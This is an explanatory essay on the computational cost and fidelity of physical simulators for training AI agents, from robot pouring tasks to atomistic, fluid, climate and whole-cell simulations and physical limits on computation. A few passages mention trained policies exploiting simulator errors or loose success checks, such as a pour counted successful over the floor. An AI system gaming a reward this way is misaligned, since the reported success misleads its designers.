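# Can high-fidelity physical simulators be built to train AI agents?

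## What a training simulator computes and what fidelity means

A physical simulator is a computer program that represents part of the world and calculates how it changes over time. Artificial intelligence researchers use simulators to train agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent acts in the simulator, receives the results and improves by trial and error before anyone connects it to a real machine. Failed attempts break nothing, and thousands of copies of the simulator can run at once. However, the agent learns from whatever the simulator computes, including its mistakes.

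When a real robot arm is trained to pour water from a flask into a mug, somebody must refill the flask and wipe the table after each attempt. A simulator resets the task by loading a saved starting state into memory.

### One cycle of training

The state is the simulator's description of the world at one moment. For the pouring robot, it contains the angle and speed of every joint, the positions of the flask and mug, and the water, which most simulators represent as small particles. The agent normally receives only an observation, which is what the robot's sensors would report in that state, such as a camera image, the joint angles, and perhaps a sound. The policy, a trained function that is nearly always a neural network, turns the observation into an action, such as a target position for each joint. The simulator then computes the next state from the current state and the action. Each step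 also produces a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of how robots move from simulation to reality, put this in the standard notation of the field. A transition function T gives the next state from the state s and action a, an observation function O gives the sensor readings, and a reward function R scores the result. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

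J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sum runs over the steps t of one attempt, called an episode. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes an early reward count for more than the same reward later.

Each step has more parts in working software, and *Isaac Lab* (2025), the technical report on NVIDIA's robot-training software, lists them in order. The program converts the policy's output into motor commands and runs one or more short physics updates, rendering images when they are due. It then checks whether the episode is over, computes the reward, resets any finished copies and assembles the next observation. The physics engine therefore often updates several times for each policy command. In *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark for robots that must act on time, the policy issues a command every 20 milliseconds and the physics engine divides that interval into five updates of 4 milliseconds each. Short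 updates are needed because forces between touching bodies can rise and vanish faster than a policy needs to react, and the contact solver, the part of the engine that computes these forces, makes errors if the time step is too long.

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts the policy after a batch of episodes so that actions that led to better returns than expected become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the slightly altered policy.

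Designers also have to define what counts as a successful pour, and their definitions differ widely. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) compares several earlier simulations of liquids. SoftGym measures the fraction of liquid poured. ManiSkill2 requires a liquid level within 4 millimetres of the target and fewer than 100 spilt particles. LabUtopia checks whether the container has tilted past a set angle, and on that check alone a robot could succeed while holding the beaker over the floor. Better physics does not fix this kind of error, in which the simulator records a success for an episode that would fail in reality. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls it an objective gap.

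### What a training run costs

The computation in a training run is, to a first approximation,

C = N × (physics + rendering + policy)

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes in the whole run, and the bracket holds the computation for one step. Physics advances the state, rendering produces the images and other sensor data, and the policy term covers choosing an action and that step's share of the learning updates. We can measure the computation in FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) or in time on a given machine.

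Rendering is unnecessary if the policy reads positions and speeds straight from the state. If the policy uses cameras, rendering often takes more computing time than anything else, and *Isaac Lab* says that it "typically dominates" in tasks that depend on perception. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, gives speeds that allow a rough estimate of rendering time for a single copy of the simulation on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). Without images, the program completes 360 to 550 control steps per second, so physics and the robot's low-level controller take about 2 to 3 milliseconds per step. Three small camera images reduce the rate to 210 to 278, so the images add roughly 2 milliseconds. Larger images, with seven times as many pixels, slow the program by at most a further 8%, so most of the rendering time at these sizes is evidently a fixed overhead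 for producing any image at all. Stanford's *Simulating Virtual Worlds to Train Agents* (2023), a university lecture, attributes this to the fact that one small image leaves most of a modern GPU idle, so newer simulators draw the images for hundreds of worlds in a single request.

A simulator's speed can be measured by its real-time factor or its throughput. The real-time factor is the number of simulated seconds per real second. *BiGym 2.0*, in which each control step covers 20 milliseconds, has a factor of 7 to 11 without images and 4 to 6 with them. A factor below 1 means that a simulated pour takes longer than a real one. Throughput is the total number of steps per real second across all copies running in parallel, so it can be high even when each copy is slow. On eight GPUs, *Isaac Lab* reports more than 900,000 steps per second for a hand that grasps and lifts an object, and more than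 1.6 million for an arm that opens a drawer. Both figures include learning time, and neither task uses cameras.

Throughput matters so much because trial and error makes N large. A ten-second pour at 50 actions per second contains 500 actions, and the outcome may be one number, the share of the water that ended up in the mug. It is impossible to tell from that number which actions caused the spill, so the algorithm has to compare many episodes to separate useful actions from lucky ones, and repeat this for tall mugs, full flasks and thick liquids. An untrained policy also rarely hits the mug in its first episodes, so it has little to learn from.

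The choice of algorithm also affects how much simulation training requires. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes proximal policy optimization as the de facto standard for this sort of training. That method learns from episodes the current policy has just produced, then discards them. Alternatives that reuse old episodes have begun to work at scale, and the 15-minute training time in the title comes from combining one of them with massively parallel simulation.

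Actual training runs show how large N can be. According to Stanford's lecture, an agent learning to reach given coordinates in a scanned building needs billions of steps to beat older methods that involve no learning. The lecture cites a system that completed 2.5 billion steps in 48 hours on one consumer GPU. *Manipulate as Human* (2025) trained an arm to hammer a nail with 2,048 parallel copies, 60,000 rounds of learning and 11 hours on one GPU. Even at one step per copy per round, that is 123 million steps, or about four weeks of continuous hammering at 20 milliseconds per step. A billion steps of that length would take a real robot 231 days nonstop, compared with under 20 minutes for a simulator running 900,000 steps per second.

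A robot needs far fewer attempts when it copies a person. *FlowVLA* (2026) trained a real robot to pour water from a coffee pot using 758 demonstrations, in which people steered the robot by remote control, and no simulated practice. This reduces N but requires human labour, and new liquids and containers require more of it. The same work collected 446 more demonstrations for cooking oil. Simulation is attractive where computation costs less than people's time.

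### Four things that "high fidelity" can mean

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's behaviour matches the real system's in the respects that matter for a stated purpose. People use "high fidelity" to mean at least four properties, and a simulator can have one without the others.

The most obvious part of fidelity is correct dynamics, which means that things move as they would in reality. Water should leave the flask at the right rate, and the mug should slide when the flask knocks it. *SCOOP'D* (2025), a study of robots that scoop solids out of liquid, reports that three popular robot simulators, PyBullet, MuJoCo and Isaac Gym, do not support liquid manipulation. Any of them might reproduce the arm's motion very well and still be unable to simulate pouring. Simulators can also get the solid parts wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues list robot limbs that bend under load, friction that varies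 with speed, and batteries whose voltage sags so that the motors deliver less force than the simulator assumes. Such errors do more harm in training than in ordinary engineering work, because the learning algorithm searches for whatever raises the reward. If simulated water can leak through the wall of the mug, or a slippery flask sticks to the gripper, the policy may come to depend on that error.

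Realistic sensor data and accurate physics are separate requirements. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, warns that simplified contact physics and coarse time steps can produce motion that looks plausible but is dynamically wrong. A realistic image of pouring water is therefore poor evidence that the simulated flow is correct. A simulator can also model the physics but lack useful sensor data. In *The Sound of Simulation*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used a simulator with photorealistic images and a model of the liquid, but no sound. People use sound to judge how full a vessel is, and computing it from physics takes a lot of computation. The team instead generated it from video with a neural network tuned on 1,031 clips of real pouring. They trained policies only on simulated pours, some with sound and some without, and tested them on a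 real arm. When the robot poured water from a metal thermos into a metal mug, it missed the target amount by an average of 47% with vision alone and 37% with vision and sound. Each condition had only twelve pours and the results varied widely, but sound lowered the average error in all eight combinations of liquid and vessel.

A third property is the breadth of the world, meaning how many different situations the simulator can present. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* describes SoftGym's pouring task as having one liquid and box-shaped cups that move without a robot holding them. Even if the water were simulated perfectly, an agent trained there would have no experience of a mug with a handle. Wang and colleagues chose breadth, matching their real workspace only loosely and varying the liquid's density and viscosity, the size of the vessels, the lighting and the camera position. Breadth leaves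 less computation for the other properties, since every new mug adds to N and better water increases the computation needed for each step. Stanford's lecture argues for breadth, citing experiments in virtual houses in which many varied scenes trained better agents than a few photorealistic ones.

Last, a simulator may have to model the behaviour of other people and animals. Somebody may reach for the mug in the middle of the pour, or a cat may jump onto the table. Physical laws constrain how a hand can move, but they are of little practical use for predicting when a person will reach for something. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators typically represent people as simplified agents with preset motion patterns and a few basic reactions, and a policy can learn to exploit these false assumptions. The simplifications hardly matter for a robot alone in a kitchen, but they may matter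 more than any error in the physics for an agent that is supposed to learn to work among people.

### The sim-to-real gap

Aljalbout and colleagues separate two quantities that roboticists often run together. One is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, in their dynamics and in what the sensors report. The other is the difference in how a given policy performs:

gap(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

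Here, the sim-to-real gap means this difference in performance. If the return is the share of water that lands in the mug, and the robot lands 95% in simulation and 60% in reality, the gap is 35 percentage points. The gap alone doesn't measure how good a policy is, because a policy that misses both mugs entirely has a gap of zero.

The distinction matters because a simulator can be wrong in many ways that don't affect performance. The same survey holds that an exact replica of reality is neither achievable nor necessary, provided the policy tolerates the differences. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Truong and colleagues suggesting that lower-fidelity simulation can improve how robots navigate real buildings. It also cites earlier work in which agents exploited quirks of the simulator to move through space that a real robot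 could not cross. A simpler simulator may have fewer misleading details for the agent to learn, and each step takes less computation, so the agent can train on more steps. It is doubtful that this benefit carries over from navigation to pouring, because finding a doorway depends mostly on geometry, while pouring depends on how the liquid flows.

How much fidelity a simulator needs therefore depends on the task. *Physical AI* proposes testing whether the model reproduces the events that change the correct action, such as a grasp slipping or a support giving way. By this test, simulating most walking requires only rigid bodies joined by hinges and motors, while simulating cloth, cables and food requires models of how materials deform. For pouring, the simulator must correctly predict when water starts over the lip of the flask and when the mug is nearly full, but the exact shape of the splash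 can be wrong. A robot simulator is unsuitable for drug design because whether a molecule sticks to a protein depends on forces between atoms, which the simulator doesn't model.

Full-fidelity simulation, at the far end, starts from basic physical laws and leaves out nothing that could affect the outcome. Aljalbout and colleagues consider perfect fidelity computationally infeasible even for realistic robot tasks, so anyone building a working simulator must choose what to omit. How far this way of training can go depends on what resources fidelity requires, how much fidelity training needs, and whether that much can be achieved before capable AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work skilled people do, including research. The last condition may be circular, because building better simulators is itself research. If only capable AI could do enough of that research, the simulators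 would come too late to train the first such system.

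## What it costs to simulate matter from basic physics

Physicists know the equations of ordinary matter well enough for almost anything a training simulator could need, but solving them takes too much arithmetic for full-fidelity simulation. Scientists reduce the arithmetic by using coarser descriptions, such as treating each atom as a single unit instead of modeling its electrons and nucleus, or treating many atoms as a smooth fluid. A coarser description lets the same computer simulate a far larger system, but the simulator can no longer predict the details left out.

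### Electrons and nuclei

The Schrödinger equation is the usual starting point for the quantum mechanics of matter:

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = Ĥψ

The wavefunction ψ contains everything that quantum mechanics can predict about a group of particles. The Hamiltonian Ĥ represents their energy of motion and their electrical attraction and repulsion, and ħ is a constant of nature. Simulation is difficult because ψ has a value for every possible arrangement of all the particles, so for N particles it depends on 3N coordinates. On a plain grid with 10 points along each coordinate, one electron requires 1,000 numbers, two require a million, and each additional electron multiplies the total by 1,000.

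A water molecule has ten electrons, so storing its ψ on this grid takes 10³⁰ numbers, even if the nuclei stay still. *Simulating many-engine spacecraft* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) lists the memory of El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2025, as 5.6 petabytes, which is enough for at most four electrons. Chemists use far more compact representations to solve small molecules almost exactly. But on an ordinary computer, every known method that is both general and exact needs time or memory that grows exponentially with the number of particles. A quantum computer could in principle follow ψ without that growth, but nobody has built one large enough to do it for a useful piece of matter.

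Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the density of electrons at each point in ordinary space, which depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. The standard version solves an equation for one electron at a time (in units that remove the constants):

[−½∇² + v(r)] φᵢ(r) = εᵢ φᵢ(r), with n(r) = Σ |φᵢ(r)|²

Here φᵢ is an orbital, εᵢ is its energy, n is the density, and v is the potential acting on each electron. Since v depends on n, the program starts with an estimated density, solves for the orbitals, computes a new density, and repeats until the density stops changing. It also has to keep the orbitals mathematically independent of one another. N orbitals form about N² pairs, and the list of numbers describing each orbital also grows with N, so the computation grows roughly as N³. Doubling the number of atoms therefore requires about eight times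 as much computation.

DFT is exact in principle, but nobody knows the exact form of v, so calculations use approximations. These can give wrong answers for weak attractions between molecules or for the speed of a chemical reaction.

Even on the largest computers, quantum simulations cover only tiny amounts of matter. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL recognized with five Gordon Bell Prize finalists for HPC achievements* (2025) describes two that ran on Frontier, the laboratory's exascale computer (one that performs at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). One simulated up to 17,574 atoms of lithium hydride, and the other simulated a transistor of 42,240 atoms at 1.15 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Both treat the interactions between electrons in more detail than standard DFT, so they need more computation per atom. In liquid water, 42,240 atoms would fill a cube about 7.5 nanometres wide. If computation grew with the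 cube of the number of atoms, simulating a 250 ml glass of water would take about 2 × 10⁶² times as much as simulating that cube. Some DFT programs achieve nearly linear growth by ignoring the influence of distant electrons, which works in materials where that influence fades quickly.

### Atoms as moving particles

Molecular dynamics drops the electrons and treats each atom as a point that obeys Newton's second law:

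mᵢ d²rᵢ/dt² = −∂U/∂rᵢ

The energy U comes from a formula called a force field. It includes spring-like terms for chemical bonds, electrical forces between charged atoms, and a term that attracts atoms at moderate distances and repels them at very short ones. Most of these forces fade quickly with distance, so the program computes them only between nearby atoms, and doubling the number of atoms roughly doubles the work. Electrical forces reach further, but with a standard method the work of computing them grows only slightly faster than the number of atoms.

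Time is the harder problem. A hydrogen atom in water vibrates against its oxygen atom about once every 10 femtoseconds, or 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. The program needs several steps for each vibration, so the usual time step is about one femtosecond. Holding the bonds rigid allows a step of about two femtoseconds.

With an ordinary force field, chemical bonds never form or break, so simulated water can flow and boil but cannot rust a nail. Neural networks trained on DFT results can reproduce some of this chemistry, but they need more computation per atom.

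According to *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, state-of-the-art simulations contain hundreds of millions of atoms and cover only short periods of a cell's life. To simulate larger systems, researchers usually merge several atoms into one particle, which reduces the number of particles and permits a longer time step. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes such a model of a very small bacterium, with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. The model cell is 200 nanometres wide, about half the real cell's diameter, to keep the computation tractable.

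### One second of a glass of water

A 250 ml glass holds about 8.4 × 10²⁴ water molecules, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ atoms. One second contains 10¹⁵ steps of a femtosecond. If each atom costs 1,000 FLOP per step, the total is

2.5 × 10²⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 1,000 = 2.5 × 10⁴³ FLOP

A computer running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would finish in about 8 × 10¹⁷ years, nearly 60 million times the age of the universe.

The 1,000 FLOP is an assumption, but a count of the forces gives a rough check. Water has about 100 atoms per cubic nanometre. Suppose the program computes forces between all atoms within half a nanometre of each other. Each atom then has about 50 neighbours. One calculation serves both members of a pair, so that makes 25 pairs per atom, and at 40 FLOP per pair the cost is 1,000 FLOP. Many simulations use a distance of one nanometre, which gives about 420 neighbours and 8,400 FLOP, before the long-range electrical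 forces. The assumed figure is therefore on the low side. The answer changes in direct proportion to it:

| FLOP per atom and step | Basis | Total FLOP | Years at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossibly cheap | 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | Forces within 0.5 nanometres | 2.5 × 10⁴³ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10,000 | Forces within 1 nanometre, plus long-range forces | 2.5 × 10⁴⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | A neural network instead of a formula (rough guess) | 2.5 × 10⁴⁶ | 8 × 10²⁰ |

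The simulation is infeasible under any plausible figure. It would also need too much memory, since storing three coordinates and three velocity components for every atom would take about 200 billion times the memory of the El Capitan supercomputer.

There is also a limit to how much extra processors can speed up a simulation. They can divide the atoms among themselves, but they have to compute the steps in order, because each step starts from the result of the one before. Even if a machine of unlimited size completed each step in a microsecond, which is less time than large computers typically need to coordinate their processors, 10¹⁵ steps would take about 32 years.

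On the same assumptions, an exascale computer at perfect efficiency could simulate one cubic micrometre of water for one microsecond in a little over a day. A simulation of this size is useful for studying how a protein folds or how a drug enters a membrane, but not for training a robot to pour water.

### Fluids without molecules

For pouring, nobody needs the molecules. The flow of water at everyday scales follows the Navier–Stokes equations, which treat it as a continuous substance with a velocity u and a pressure p at every point:

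ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u, with ∇·u = 0

Density is ρ and viscosity is μ. The left side is mass times acceleration, and the right side is the force from pressure and internal friction. The condition ∇·u = 0 means the water doesn't compress. A program divides the space into a grid of cells and updates the values in each cell at every time step.

Halving the grid spacing doubles the number of cells in each direction, so a three-dimensional grid has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many. The time step must also shrink by half, because most methods become unstable if the fluid, or a wave in it, crosses more than about one cell per step. The amount of computation therefore grows by a factor of 8 × 2 = 16. By the same arithmetic, ten times finer detail in every direction requires 10,000 times as much computation.

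The Reynolds number determines how much detail a flow contains. It is

Re = UL/ν

where U is a typical speed, L is a typical size, and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. At low values, friction keeps the flow smooth. At high values the flow is turbulent, and large eddies break into smaller ones until friction damps them out at a size of roughly L/Re^(3/4). To resolve the smallest eddies, a grid needs about Re^(3/4) cells in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in total. The number of steps also grows as Re^(3/4). Multiplying the two gives Re³, so doubling the speed of a flow makes it eight times as expensive to simulate in full.

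Water stirred at 10 centimetres per second in a glass 7 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 7,000. Its smallest eddies are around 0.09 millimetres across, so simulating one second of stirring requires 340 million cells and 1,100 time steps. Wilfong and colleagues measured 3.83 nanoseconds per cell per step on one NVIDIA GH200 chip. At that speed, the simulation would take about 24 minutes, although their program simulates gases and a splashing water surface would add work. Simulating the water as individual molecules instead of a smooth fluid would take 8 × 10¹⁷ years on an exascale machine.

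That is still slow for training. At this rate, simulating a billion control steps of 20 milliseconds each would take one chip about 900 years, or 10,000 chips about a month. Training a robot to pour using fully resolved water is therefore conceivable, but it would take so much computing that most designers would accept a coarser simulation of the liquid.

Because of the cube law, full simulation takes an enormous amount of computation at engineering scales. *Large-Scale Direct Numerical Simulations of Turbulence Using GPUs and Modern Fortran* (Karp, Massaro and colleagues, 2022) describes the first fully resolved simulation of flow around a Flettner rotor, a spinning cylinder that propels a ship, at a Reynolds number of 30,000. A real rotor 4 metres wide in a wind of 10 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 2.7 million, so simulating it in full would take around 700,000 times as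 much computation.

*Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) describes a turbulence program that ran on 4,096 of Frontier's nodes with 32,768 grid points in each direction, or 35 trillion in total. By the scaling rule, ignoring constant factors, that corresponds to a Reynolds number of about a million. An airliner's wing has a Reynolds number in the tens of millions, so engineers resolve only the large eddies and use approximate formulas for the effect of the small ones.

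Even a fully resolved flow simulation leaves out the random motion of molecules. *Molecular Fluctuations Inhibit Intermittency in Compressible Turbulence* (2025) reports that this motion suppresses intermittency, the tendency of small-scale turbulence to come in rare, violent bursts. The simulations took 1.5 to 2 million steps each and about 15,000 GPU-hours in total. The effect occurs at scales far too small for a robot to detect.

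### The quadrillion-variable rocket exhaust

The largest fluid simulation so far models rockets with many engines, whose exhaust plumes can collide and throw hot gas back at the base of the vehicle. Wilfong and colleagues report that earlier simulations of this problem stopped at seven engines and about 10 million grid points. Their program stores five variables in every cell: density, energy, and momentum in three directions. Each variable counts as one degree of freedom, so 200 trillion cells have a quadrillion degrees of freedom.

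| Computer | Grid cells | Degrees of freedom | Kind of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 200 trillion | 1 quadrillion | Scaling test |
| El Capitan | 113 trillion | 565 trillion | Scaling test |
| Alps (Switzerland) | 45 trillion | 225 trillion | Scaling test |
| Alps | 3.3 trillion | 16.5 trillion | 33-engine flow, 16 hours |

A scaling test measures how fast a program runs as the computer and the problem grow, and it needs only a few steps. Public accounts have blurred the difference between these tests and full simulations. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Gordon Bell finalist team pushes scale of rocket simulation on El Capitan* (2025) first credits El Capitan with the quadrillion figure, but later assigns it to Frontier. OLCF's *New CFD Methodology Supersizes Results* (2025), from the centre that runs Frontier, presents the 200-trillion-cell run as the simulation of 33 engines.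 According to the research paper, the 33-engine simulation had 3.3 trillion cells and ran on Alps. A later paper on the same method, *Shocks without shock capturing* (2026), gives the same number of cells.

Nobody has used the largest grid for a long simulation because it would take too much computing time. At the speed the team reports for Frontier in the low-precision format of the record run, one step on 200 trillion cells takes about 66 seconds. If that grid covered the 33-engine layout, each engine outlet would be roughly 2,400 cells across. Gas can cross at most about one cell per step, so simulating the exhaust as it travels the width of a single outlet would take the whole machine at least 43 hours.

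This simulation also leaves out combustion and the engines. It models a single-component ideal gas, which it injects at ten times the speed of sound where the engine outlets would be.

Shock waves, the abrupt jumps in pressure that form in such flows, are too thin for any practical grid to resolve, as the project's leader notes in *CFD at 1 quadrillion degrees of freedom* (Bryngelson, 2026). A shock is about as thick as the distance a molecule travels between collisions, which is roughly 70 nanometres in ordinary air. If an outlet were one metre wide, the 600 cells across it in the Alps run would each measure 1.7 millimetres. Shrinking them to 70 nanometres would multiply the computation by about 3 × 10¹⁷. The team instead added an artificial pressure term that spreads each shock over a few cells and preserves the flow on either side. This method is the main reason the program is about four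 times faster than its predecessor.

### The Earth at 1.25 kilometres

*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, sea ice, land, vegetation and carbon cycle together on a grid with 1.25 km spacing. The model has 7.9 × 10¹¹ degrees of freedom. It simulated 145.7 days per day of computing on 20,480 GH200 chips of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, and 91.8 days per day on 8,192 chips of Alps, another supercomputer.

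The team timed three simulated hours, which take about 74 seconds at the higher speed. The timing excluded start-up, and the run wrote no results to disk until it finished. The speed is therefore a benchmark result, though the team planned to use the same set-up for a simulation of 13 months.

Refining the atmosphere grid takes less extra computation than the rule of 16 predicts when only the horizontal spacing becomes finer. Between the team's 10 km and 1.25 km versions, the horizontal spacing halves three times, which gives 64 times as many columns of air. Both versions have 90 vertical levels. The time step falls from 75 to 10 seconds, which means 7.5 times as many steps, so the atmosphere takes about 480 times as much computation. That is close to the factor of 8³ = 512 expected if two directions and the time step each become eight times finer. Refining the vertical spacing by the same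 amount would have raised the expected factor to 8⁴ = 4,096.

Klocke and colleagues use the same cube rule to compare their model with earlier ones. An American model of the atmosphere and land simulated 458 days per day with 3.25 km spacing. By the cube rule, it would simulate 26 days per day at 1.25 km on the same hardware.

The model ran 32.7 times faster than real time on 2,048 chips, only 4.5 times its speed on a tenth as many. Parallel hardware works well for running a larger world, or more copies of a small one, but it does much less to speed up a single copy. That suits reinforcement learning, as long as each copy takes little compute.

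One model runs 146 times faster than real time, but it doesn't include people, buildings or individual trees. Each grid cell is large enough to contain a village. The model uses formulas to approximate everything smaller than a cell, including the formation of cloud droplets, and represents all vegetation with at most 11 categories of plant. An agent could use it to learn how rainfall responds to a change in land use, but not to learn tasks such as crossing a street.

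### A bacterium that divides

The most detailed simulation of a whole organism covers a much smaller system and runs far more slowly. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the full cycle of growth, DNA copying and division in three dimensions for JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to fewer than 500 genes. Simulating one 105-minute cycle took four to six days on two GPUs, 55 to 82 times as long as the real cycle, according to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). The team ran 50 cycles with an allocation of 15,000 GPU-hours.

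Simulating the same cell atom by atom through one 105-minute cycle would take nearly 700,000 years on an exascale computer. A sphere 400 nanometres wide with the atomic density of water contains about 3.4 billion atoms, and the cycle contains 6.3 × 10¹⁸ steps of one femtosecond. At 1,000 FLOP per atom per step, the simulation would require about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The actual project used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per cycle, a trillion times less, if each of its GPUs sustained 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

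The team saved that factor of a trillion by using a different method for each part of the cell. Yates (2026) explains in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the model averages the motion of individual molecules and tracks where they are and when they react. The DNA follows Brownian dynamics, in which random kicks replace collisions with the surrounding water, so the program doesn't have to simulate the water. An earlier model of this chromosome, in *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell*, used one particle for every 10 base pairs, or about 54,000 particles for the whole genome.

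Simulating DNA replication nearly doubled the computing time until the team ran it on a separate GPU. The model also omits some interactions between molecules and simulates growth partly from measurements, using microscope images to constrain how the cell's shape changes.

The researchers checked the results against several kinds of laboratory data. On average, the length of the simulated cell cycle was within two minutes of the real one. The model also reproduced the number of ribosomes (the cell's protein factories), the distribution of proteins and how long messenger RNA lasts before it breaks down. The simulated ratio of DNA near the point where copying starts to DNA near the point where it ends matched the ratio found by sequencing real cells.

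This is strong evidence that the parts work together, but it isn't a blind test. Yates reports that the team repeatedly refined the model in response to experiments, so some of the agreement comes from fitting. It is less clear how well the model would predict the behavior of a cell with a deleted gene or one exposed to an unfamiliar drug, and an agent learning to do biology would need those predictions.

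### Why a perfect program still cannot predict the path

More computation would not remove every limit on prediction. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially:

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the initial difference, δ(t) is the difference after time t, and λ is a rate that depends on the system. An error reaches a size Δ after a time of roughly

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

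Forecast length grows only with the logarithm of the starting accuracy, so measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by a fixed amount, 2.3/λ, however good the measurement already was. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather model from a printout that had rounded its numbers to three decimal places, and the new forecast soon looked nothing like the original. The practical limit for forecasting real weather is about two weeks.

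In liquid water, small errors in the positions of molecules grow by a factor of e about every picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). An ordinary computer's rounding error, about one part in 10¹⁶, would become as large as the positions after about 40 picoseconds. So even if someone finished simulating the glass of water, the molecules would be in the wrong places for practically the entire second. The temperature, pressure and rate of flow could still be correct, because they are averages over enormous numbers of molecules.

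Wilfong and colleagues simulated the flow from three rocket engines with numbers stored at different precisions. The flow looked identical in double and single precision but different in half precision, because the larger rounding errors set off the turbulence sooner. The team expects that over longer times the plumes will have the same general structure at every precision, even though individual eddies differ. Similarly, no two simulated minimal cells are alike, although there the program adds randomness deliberately. The minimal-cell team compares their averages and spreads with experiment.

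For much of training, a simulator only needs to match the statistics of real behavior, because the goal is a high average return. A robot learning to pour water needs to practice on pours that vary as real ones do, since a policy that memorized one exact splash would be useless for the next. The robot also watches the water and corrects its movements several times a second, so it needs predictions to be accurate for only a fraction of a second, before small errors grow much.

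Errors in the physics still matter in chaotic systems, however. If the simulated water is too thick, or a contact solver lets the mug slip too easily, the average will be wrong however many episodes are run. Rare events also take a lot of computation to measure. Estimating the frequency of a spill that happens once in 10,000 pours to within about 10% requires around a million simulated pours, which favours fast, approximate simulators over slow, exact ones.

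Other tasks depend on the particular path a system takes, such as forecasting next month's storm over a given city or predicting how one patient's tumour will evolve. An agent can still learn from a simulator how storms and tumours generally behave, but it will need fresh measurements of the real system to keep its predictions accurate.

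## Simulating a planet and re-running evolution

An exascale machine would need 8 × 10¹⁷ years to simulate one second of a glass of water atom by atom. Faster computers would shorten that time, but physics limits how much computing any machine can do with a given amount of energy. Researchers have used such limits to argue about simulating a whole planet. Others have estimated the computation needed to repeat the evolution of human intelligence. Evolution is the only process known to have produced intelligence of that kind, and it worked by trial and error in a physical world.

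### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information produces heat. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, so the computer's entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Releasing heat Q at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

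Q ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the background radiation in space, it is about a hundred times less.

Present computers use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. A supercomputer that runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 25 megawatts uses 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for each FLOP. If one FLOP erases 100 to 1,000 bits, the minimum at room temperature is between 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so efficiency could in principle improve by a factor of roughly 10 million to 100 million. Even then, the 2.5 × 10⁴³ FLOP needed to simulate the glass of water would take at least 7 × 10²⁴ joules, more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year.

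### The Earth in full detail

The astrophysicist Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, used Landauer's bound to test the idea that our world is a program running on somebody's computer. He began with the Bekenstein bound, a result from the theory of black holes that limits how much information can fit inside a sphere:

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here I is the number of bits, R is the radius of the sphere, E is the energy inside it (including the energy equivalent of its mass), and c is the speed of light. Vazza took this maximum as the memory the simulation needs, then multiplied it by the energy needed to erase one bit at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. He did this for the visible universe, the Earth in full, and the Earth at the coarsest resolution he considered compatible with experiments.

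| Simulation | Smallest detail (metres) | Bits | Energy to erase them once (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth in full | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁵² |
| Earth at coarse resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

Simulating a copy of the visible universe would take 3 × 10³⁰ times the roughly 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules it contains. Simulating the full Earth would take roughly the energy that a globular cluster, a ball of several hundred thousand stars, would release if all its mass turned into energy. Vazza assumes that the computer would have to use about that much again at every time step. The computer would also need to be at least about 70% as wide as Jupiter, or the energy inside it would collapse into a black hole.

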